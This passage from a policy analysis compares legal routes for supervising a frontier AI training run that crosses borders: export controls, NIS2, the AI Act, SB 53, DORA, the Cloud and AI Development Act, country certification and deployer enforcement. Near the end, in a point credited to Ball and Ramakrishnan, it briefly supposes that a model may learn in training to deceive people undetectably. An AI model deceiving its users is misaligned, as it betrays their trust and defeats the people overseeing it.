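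The legal basis is less secure than the commercial pressure. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (January 2026) reported that the Bureau did not consider cloud computing an export, and that cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule has always prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies. A foreign data centre operator facing a penalty for conduct in 2024 would have good grounds to dispute that interpretation.

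The Remote Access Security Act would settle the matter for the future by letting the Bureau regulate remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress begins in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, so similar provisions could become law through that bill instead.

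Even with that power, the Bureau would not supervise frontier developers in general, because the licence requirement depends on where the customer or the model's recipient is based, not on how dangerous the model is. A French developer that sold only to Europeans could train a model of any size in a Norwegian data centre without needing a licence under the new restriction.

The United States briefly had a rule aimed at the models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally abolished it.

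### Confidentiality and commercial interests

Developers have good reason to object if a cloud company reads their work or reports on it to a government. Heim and colleagues reply that chip-hours, power readings and network measurements contain no code or training data, and that suppliers already collect most of them for billing and maintenance. They also suggest that suppliers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

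This protects the content of the work better than it protects the developer's plans. The size and timing of a training run are valuable to a competitor, and a supplier may also be a competitor. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic and competes with it. Any reporting duty would therefore need strict limits on which of the supplier's staff could see the records.

A supplier may also share its customer's financial interests. Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, as Amazon does with Anthropic. If rapid progress makes both companies richer, the supplier has little reason to report a suspicious run and some reason to hide it. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly a licence that a dishonest supplier could lose. With those safeguards, a supplier's report would still be useful, but the authority would need enough staff to check the supplier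 as well as the developer.

When a developer owns its machines, it has no independent supplier. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, which includes in-house computing, a company like Meta would keep records on itself. Inspectors could compare those records with electricity bills and chip sellers' invoices, and a public register of advanced chips would make this easier. But the authority would be supervising the developer directly and would need jurisdiction over it.

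### Runs divided among suppliers

Heim and colleagues want each supplier to consider how fast a customer could compute, as well as how many operations the customer has completed, to detect runs that developers split among suppliers. In the eleven-site example, each site stays just under the AI Act's threshold, but its chips could have performed up to 2.4 × 10^25 operations. However, a capacity threshold also catches customers whose chips sit idle or run many small jobs.

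Suppliers could also share information about their customers. Egan and Heim warn that such exchanges between competitors may break antitrust law, and ask the American authorities to publish guidance on what they would allow. One way to limit the exchange is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the others.

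If a single authority received every supplier's reports, it could add them up, and competing suppliers would not need to exchange information. Under the NIS2 jurisdiction rule, however, reports on the same customer would go to authorities in different countries, which would have to cooperate to calculate the total.

### Conflicting orders from two states

A supplier with machines in many countries can receive conflicting orders. The United States' CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. But Article 48 of the GDPR generally allows a foreign authority's demand for personal data to be recognized only if an international agreement supports it.

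Records of chip-hours contain hardly any personal data, so this conflict matters less for training runs than for email. Identity checks involve more personal data, since Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses, birth dates and identity-document numbers of a customer's owners and key staff. A cloud company that sent those details about Europeans to the US government could have to answer to a European data protection authority.

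Orders about whom to serve may be even harder to reconcile. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 1,000 accelerators in Finland from the Luxembourg company. This exceeds the American limit of about 750, so the cloud company must stop the service if the US government refuses a licence. The customer might then ask a court in Luxembourg to enforce the contract. Unless the contract covered this situation, the supplier would have to choose, and it would probably obey the US government because it can pay damages to one customer but can't run a cloud business without chips.

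Heim and colleagues think governments will have to negotiate. In one arrangement they suggest, the supplier would report to the customer's own government, if it is an ally, and that government would share some of the information with the United States. They also want an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and they discuss making access to advanced chips conditional on joining such a system. The Bureau's threats against countries that tolerate evasion also use access to chips as leverage, but the United States set those conditions alone.

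Governments also have reasons to distrust foreign reporting schemes. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services on request, and American intelligence orders to Microsoft covered at least 42,000 accounts in 2022. A report listing Europe's largest AI projects would interest both governments for reasons other than safety.

### Who would receive the cloud company's report?

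The table shows what each existing rule or possible extension would achieve for the hypothetical run, half in Finland and half in Texas, assuming the Luxembourg company rents out the Finnish machines.

| Rule | Who receives a report | What it covers | Could the recipient stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 today | Poland or Luxembourg | Security incidents at the cloud company | Only by taking insecure Finnish machines offline |
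| NIS2 with customer checks (hypothetical) | Poland or Luxembourg | The Finnish half | The Finnish half, if the law added that power |
| AI Act with supplier reports (hypothetical) | AI Office | The Finnish half, perhaps both | No, but it could question the developer if the model was for the EU market |
| US proposal of 2024 | Nobody, because the developer is American | Nothing | No |
| US rule of November 2026 | Nobody, for the same reason | Nothing | No |
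| US checks on domestic customers (hypothetical) | Commerce Department | Both halves | Yes, if Congress added that power |

Suppose EU law added customer checks to NIS2, and the Polish authority ordered the cloud company to stop serving the developer on day 50, when the run was half finished. The developer could restart from its latest saved copy of the weights and finish the remaining 5.2 × 10^25 operations in Texas, which would take 100 days at half the speed. Poland would have delayed the model by about 50 days. It would also have acted without knowing whether the model was dangerous, since neither the cloud company nor a cybersecurity authority would have tested it.

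The Swedish authority would learn even less from the landlord, which rents no machines to the developer but can see that the building uses a lot of power.

The AI Office could make better use of a supplier's report, because it should also have the developer's notification. If the developer had announced a run of 5 × 10^25 operations and the cloud company reported capacity for 2.6 × 10^26, the AI Office could ask the developer to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause such as idle chips or other experiments. But requiring supplier reports would take an amendment to the AI Act, and the reports would be of little use for a model meant only for customers outside the EU.

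The managers in Seattle are the only people outside the developer who can see the whole order, and both they and the developer are under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department could therefore check the supplier's report against the developer's and give orders to both, but it has no rule requiring either report. Heim and colleagues concluded that the US government would need new legal powers to make suppliers halt training by domestic developers.

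If the developer had its headquarters in Beijing instead of San Francisco, the cloud company would need a US licence to rent it the 15,000 accelerators in Finland, which would be 20 times over the Bureau's limit. No EU authority would have to approve the rental, and none would have to be told who the customer was unless the developer planned to sell the model in the EU.

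## Which other rules could assign authority, and do they fit better?

No EU authority clearly supervises the San Francisco managers during their training run. A better rule would name a single authority, give it power over the people who make the decisions, cover the model before release, and still apply if the company moved an office or some machines. Several laws and proposals use a different connecting factor from NIS2, and they meet these four tests to varying degrees.

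### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should apply to certain companies rather than to certain models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would address all of a covered company's risky work, including how it guards research secrets and vets staff.

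They compare developers with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American law mostly regulates drugs product by product. A failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, so the law regulates the bank. They think frontier AI is closer to banking because its products change constantly and their safety depends on what the company does every day.

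Critics mainly target the compute threshold, which assumes that training compute largely determines what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 weakened that assumption in September 2024. o1 improved through reinforcement learning and by computing for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

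Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and how to count a model that keeps learning after release. At 40% utilisation, the invented run reaches 10^26 operations on day 97 of 100. At 38%, it would finish at about 9.8 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If a fault then forced the developer to repeat five days of work, the model would cross the threshold only if the repeated operations counted.

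A spending test avoids that problem because it counts the whole company's spending. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the run's 72 million chip-hours would cost $180 million, far below the $1 billion limit. But a frontier developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and researchers, which would normally take its total over the limit.

The approach also covers risks that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A developer might combine a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows about them. A regulator also doesn't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, because the developer could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or selling.

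A developer that spends $1.6 billion on research could evade a spending test by splitting the work between two companies that each spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks, for example through the tests of common control in banking law. They add that an attempt would be conspicuous because so few companies are at the frontier. This seems right, provided the statute counts the whole group's spending. NIS2 is unclear on this point, which has led to disagreement over how it applies to groups.

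Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about another objection. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies that matter. They reply that the biggest developers would still pose distinctive risks, but they admit that they have no very good answer for the other companies.

The more important limitation for jurisdiction is that a spending test determines which companies a law covers but not which government applies it. The San Francisco developer could meet the same test in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo. Still, this kind of law applies to a company instead of a training run, so it is easier to combine with a rule that picks one supervisor.

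### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a model-based trigger with an entity-based one. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mix could be a sensible step towards a fully entity-based law.

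SB 53's definition of a covered developer doesn't require training or sales in California. It includes a company that has begun training and intends to exceed the threshold, so the law would cover the hypothetical developer from the first day of its run, even with half of the machines in Finland. California can also enforce the law easily because the developer's managers work there.

SB 53 gives California only modest powers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows a fine of up to €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The state gets no power under SB 53 to approve or stop a training run. If intruders copied a model's weights in Finland, the developer would have to report the theft as a critical incident only if it led to death or injury.

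New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its thresholds into line with California's, but it applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer could avoid it by doing no work there and keeping the model from New Yorkers, but that would be expensive compared with reporting. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. Each additional state gives a developer another set of definitions and another office to deal with, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with similar thresholds could still count compute differently.

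Congress could pre-empt these state laws by replacing them with a single federal one. It has been reluctant to displace them without a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress does not appear to have passed a law that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

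Federal pre-emption could help or harm oversight of the hypothetical training run. If Congress created a federal supervisor, one authority would have power over the developer's managers in San Francisco, the cloud company's managers in Seattle and the machines in Texas. If Congress cancelled the state laws without creating a supervisor, the developer would lose its current supervisors.

SB 53 therefore covers the right people and their work before release. Its authority over a developer that leaves California is less clear. A company that moved to Texas would still fit the definition, but it could argue that the US Constitution limits California's power over a business with few links to the state.

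### Regulating the building

The British government wants to assign authority over data centres by location. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in Parliament in November 2025, would bring them under the country's network-security rules as an essential service. As introduced, the bill covers sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing load, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them day to day. Many of the detailed duties depend on later regulations, so they would not apply as soon as the bill became law.

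If Finland had the same rule, a Finnish authority would supervise the data centre because it stands in Finland, whatever the landlord's managers decided in Stockholm. The landlord could not change its supervisor by moving the building into a subsidiary. A developer also could not avoid supervision by running its own data centre, as it may be able to do under NIS2, because half of the invented run would draw well over 10 megawatts.

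The inspectors would also be close to the site and could compare what they saw with electricity readings, but they would be checking the security of the building. They could reach the landlord's technicians, and perhaps its managers through the company's assets in Finland, but neither group decides what the machines compute. In Britain, the data protection regulator would supervise the machines instead of these inspectors, because it is responsible for the security of cloud services.

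A site rule would also give a run spread over eleven countries eleven supervisors. A data centre can't move, but a developer that rents can choose another one for its next run. The rule therefore works well for protecting weights in a particular place but poorly for deciding who is responsible for the model.

### A central overseer for critical suppliers

Banks, like frontier developers, depend on a few cloud companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with this by putting the most important technology suppliers under EU-level oversight, while national authorities continue to supervise the banks.

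The work belongs to three EU bodies, which are responsible for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. Under Article 31 they jointly designate a supplier as critical by considering:

- how badly its failure would disrupt financial services
- how important its financial customers are
- how much those customers rely on it for critical functions
- how easily they could replace it

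The supplier's lead overseer is then whichever of the three bodies is responsible for the kind of customer with the most total assets. If a cloud company's customers were banks with €3 trillion in assets and insurers with €1 trillion, the banking authority would lead. The location of the cloud company's offices doesn't affect the choice, so the company cannot change its overseer by moving its security team from Warsaw to Luxembourg.

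The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the European cloud companies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Equinix, which rents out data-centre space. A similar system for AI could therefore include both the American cloud company and the Stockholm landlord.

DORA also gives the overseer a company in the EU to deal with. A financial institution may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. The requirement works through the customers, who would have to find another supplier if theirs refused. The subsidiary doesn't have to own the machines, and the supplier may continue to serve Europeans from data centres outside the EU.

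An EU subsidiary alone does not put a supplier's decision-makers under the lead overseer's authority. The overseer can demand information and inspect premises in the EU. Under Article 36, it can also inspect sites abroad that the supplier uses to serve EU financial institutions, but only if the supplier consents and the foreign authorities don't object. If the supplier withholds information, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day, or about €250 million over six months.

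However, the overseer can only recommend changes to the supplier's security. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, require the banks to stop using the service, so the sanction again falls on the customers.

DORA would not cover the hypothetical run, because no bank depends on it. An AI version would need a different test of importance, such as the share of Europe's accelerators that a company controls. It would also have to address what customers do, because DORA protects customers from their suppliers' failures, whereas an overseer of frontier AI would be at least as concerned about what those customers were building. Without that change, it would strengthen supervision of the cloud company but leave the developer unsupervised. If lawmakers designated developers as well, the overseer could contact a developer's office in Dublin but would still need cooperation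 from its headquarters in San Francisco.

### Ownership and control

The other rules mostly depend on what a company does or where it does it. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, would also consider who could give the company orders, and would use this to determine which cloud services European public bodies may buy. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, which could change a good deal.

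The proposal grades cloud services by four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) describe the requirements, which build on one another. They would affect the American cloud company's EU business as follows:

| Level | Main requirements | Could the Luxembourg company qualify? |
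|---|---|---|
| 1 | Establishment in the EU, with customers' data kept there | Yes, if it can guarantee that it need not report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities |
| 2 | All staff and equipment for the service in the EU, and protection against foreign access and sanctions | Perhaps, but not while people in Seattle help to run the service |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, and staff who are generally EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as a suitable country |
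| 4 | No foreign control, and effective control over the software | No |

The American company would struggle to reach level 3. The Commission could recognise a foreign country only if it met six conditions. Two of these are that the country cannot make a cloud company enforce sanctions or embargoes that EU or national law doesn't accept, and that it does not impede the supply of up-to-date technology. American export controls on remote access to chips would make both conditions hard to meet.

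Every public body would need at least a level 1 service. Member states would assess which public activities, including in defence, policing, energy and healthcare, are important for public order. Buyers for those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4. Exceptions would apply if, for instance, no recognised service is suitable or compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The Commission could override a state's choice of level, and it could later require private companies in critical sectors to make similar assessments.

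### Which authority would assess the provider?

The proposal brings back a main-establishment rule, defined almost as it is in the Digital Services Act, and does not use the three tests in NIS2. A provider applies to the authority of the member state where it has the head office or registered office from which it runs its finances and operations, and only that state enforces the framework.

For the same service, the invented cloud company with a branch in Warsaw would probably fall under Luxembourg's authority in the new law and Poland's under NIS2, even though the proposal copies its definition of a cloud service from NIS2. If real operational control were exercised from Seattle, arguably no member state would qualify, and Article 25 provides no second test.

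Other countries would have more influence than they have under NIS2. At level 1 the provider assesses itself, and at higher levels it hires an independent auditor. The home authority then has 60 days to examine the evidence and prepare a decision. Authorities in other countries get another 60 days to object. If the home authority rejects an objection, the objecting authority can take the dispute to the Commission for a binding ruling. Small and medium-sized providers can skip this procedure at level 1.

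After recognition, an authority in another state can ask the home authority to investigate, and the home authority must normally reply within two months. The home authority can demand documents, inspect premises, question staff and impose fines. All of this concerns whether the service meets its level, so the authority could ask who controls the cloud company but would have no reason to ask what the San Francisco developer was training.

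The developer itself would fall under the framework only if it sold a cloud service to the public sector. Because of the copied definition, a ministry that wanted to buy access to a model API would first have to decide whether the API is a cloud service. The proposal defines "frontier AI" but uses the term for research funding, not supervision.

### The case for and against ownership rules

The European Commission bases its case on the EU's dependence on foreign cloud providers. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Foreign laws can require those companies to hand over data, and a foreign government could interrupt their services. The Commission argues that earlier contractual safeguards for data produced more compliance paperwork than real change.

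Some supporters wanted to go further. According to ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a critical brief published just before the proposal, 25 heads of European cloud companies asked for strict ownership criteria and for a share of public contracts reserved for European providers. France took a similar position. The Nordic and Baltic countries and the Netherlands reportedly preferred to manage the risks without a European-only rule.

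ICLE argues that legal independence is different from technical ability. In an April 2026 ranking of companies that rent out AI clusters, only three providers with headquarters in the EU appeared in the top three tiers, and one of them had emerged from the Russian company Yandex. Of the four providers the Commission had chosen for its own sovereign-cloud contract, only one appeared in those tiers. A European developer that had to use a lower-ranked cluster would lose time and money.

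The brief argued against a broad ban, but the Commission proposed something narrower. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the proposal as a risk-based approach that works through procurement and does not exclude non-EU providers. A private developer in Paris could keep renting from an American company. ICLE's argument about capability still matters for ministries that need the best models, and it would matter much more if the Commission extended the assessments to private companies.

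ICLE also doubts that European ownership prevents foreign governments from obtaining data. In *King v. OVH*, a Canadian order directed OVH, a French cloud company, to produce data held in Europe. Foreign authorities have less leverage over an EU-owned company, but they still have some if it does business in their country. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* adds that the American position on access to data does not simply divide companies into EU and non-EU.

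Uncertainty is a more immediate problem. Inside Global Tech expects public bodies to hesitate over moving to the cloud until governments finish their risk assessments, and thinks states may demand different levels for similar work.

Ownership has one clear advantage as a basis for supervising frontier AI, because a company can't easily change it. At levels 3 and 4, a European authority could also reach the people who control the service. But an American cloud company could leave the framework by giving up some public contracts and still host the same training run in Finland.

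### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international body that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country had adequate laws and enforced them. National authorities would still supervise their own developers, so the international inspectors would not need to see the developers' secrets.

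Participating countries would enforce the certificate by banning imports of goods that incorporated AI from uncertified countries and exports of advanced chips or other specialised inputs to those countries. A government that wanted its industry to have chips and customers would therefore have a reason to regulate. The proposal draws on existing aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering systems, in which international bodies check how well states supervise private companies.

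In the hypothetical case, the developer would answer to an American authority, which could question the managers in San Francisco and, if the standards required it, examine the model before release. If the developer moved to a country without rules, it would lose access to chips and to the main markets, so in theory the system would be harder to escape than any national law.

The United States would first have to join and then regulate well enough to pass. That would be difficult to bring about, because other countries could hardly threaten to withhold chips that American companies design. They could more easily pressure a small country that offered developers a refuge.

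A certificate would also leave the cross-border problem unsolved. If Finland and the United States both had one, each would be a competent supervisor, but the certificates would not show which was responsible for a run in both countries. The body would need a rule for allocating developers and runs, perhaps by the developer's headquarters, and companies would argue about where their headquarters were.

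No international body appears to have the power to certify countries in this way. The United Nations decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These can help countries agree on the facts and perhaps on standards, but neither can withhold chips or close a market.

### Enforcing the law through local deployers

A country can act before such an agreement exists. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that "deployer states", whose businesses adapt and use other countries' models, have more power than it seems, because they can act against those businesses at home. If a Spanish travel agency builds a booking assistant on the developer's model, the Spanish authority can inspect the agency, fine it, and order it to withdraw the assistant.

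They expect this to work better than the regulation of large platforms because many companies of different sizes can build AI applications. None would be powerful enough to resist a regulator, and those that followed the law would want the regulator to act against competitors that didn't. Deployers also want safer models and want developers to share the liability. If enough deployers demand the same documents or tests before buying, a local law can affect a foreign developer through its sales.

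The argument depends on a competitive market. If a few cloud companies also came to sell most AI applications, they would have the same advantages over regulators as today's platforms. The argument also requires a local business to regulate. A Spaniard who uses the developer's own chatbot deals directly with the developer, so Spain would again have to enforce its law abroad.

Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers can't deal with every risk from general-purpose models. They suggest that deployer states influence developers by forming coalitions in the international bodies that write technical standards. National standards organisations often have one vote each in these bodies, which gives small countries more weight than they have in the market. The EU already uses standards this way to some extent, since following recognised standards can help a company show that it complies with the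 AI Act.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more sceptical about laws that focus on use. A model may learn during training to deceive people, and its users generally cannot detect or correct this. Such laws can also burden many people who pose little danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill under which an employer might have needed a risk plan and an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would have decided who saw the advertisement.

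Regulating deployers therefore helps enforce rules about products but does little to enforce rules about training. The model has no customers during the hypothetical training run. If the developer keeps the finished model for internal work, or sells it only outside Spain, the Spanish authority never has anyone to inspect.

### The four tests applied to the invented run

The table assumes that Finland, the EU or other states adopted each rule and applied it to the hypothetical run. The AI Act's market test would rank high in the first column. Its rank in the third is uncertain because the AI Office is a single authority, but its power over testing is disputed.

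| Rule | Does it name a single authority? | Can the authority reach the people who decide? | Does it cover activity before release? | Is it hard to escape by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on large developers | No, several states may act | Yes, in San Francisco | Yes, but mainly through reports | Partly, though a distant state may face a legal challenge |
| One federal law on large developers | Yes, within the United States | Yes, in San Francisco and Seattle | Yes, if Congress includes it | Yes, unless the developer leaves the country |
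| UK-style rule for data centres | One for each country with a site | No, only the landlord | Only the building's security | No, the next run can go elsewhere |
| DORA-style overseer for cloud companies | Yes, for each supplier | Partly in Seattle, not in San Francisco | Only the supplier's resilience | Yes, within the EU |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Usually, for each provider | Only if European owners control the provider | No | Partly, since a provider can give up public contracts |
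| Certification of countries | Not without a further rule | Yes, if the United States takes part | Yes, if the standards require it | Yes, if enough countries take part |
| Enforcement through deployers | No, each country acts for itself | No, only the developer's customers | No | Yes for local businesses, but the developer can leave the market |

The rules that reach the San Francisco managers do so because an American authority would apply them. A Europe-wide law on large developers could name one authority and cover training, but that authority would still need American cooperation, or control over something the developer wanted in Europe, to make the managers comply.
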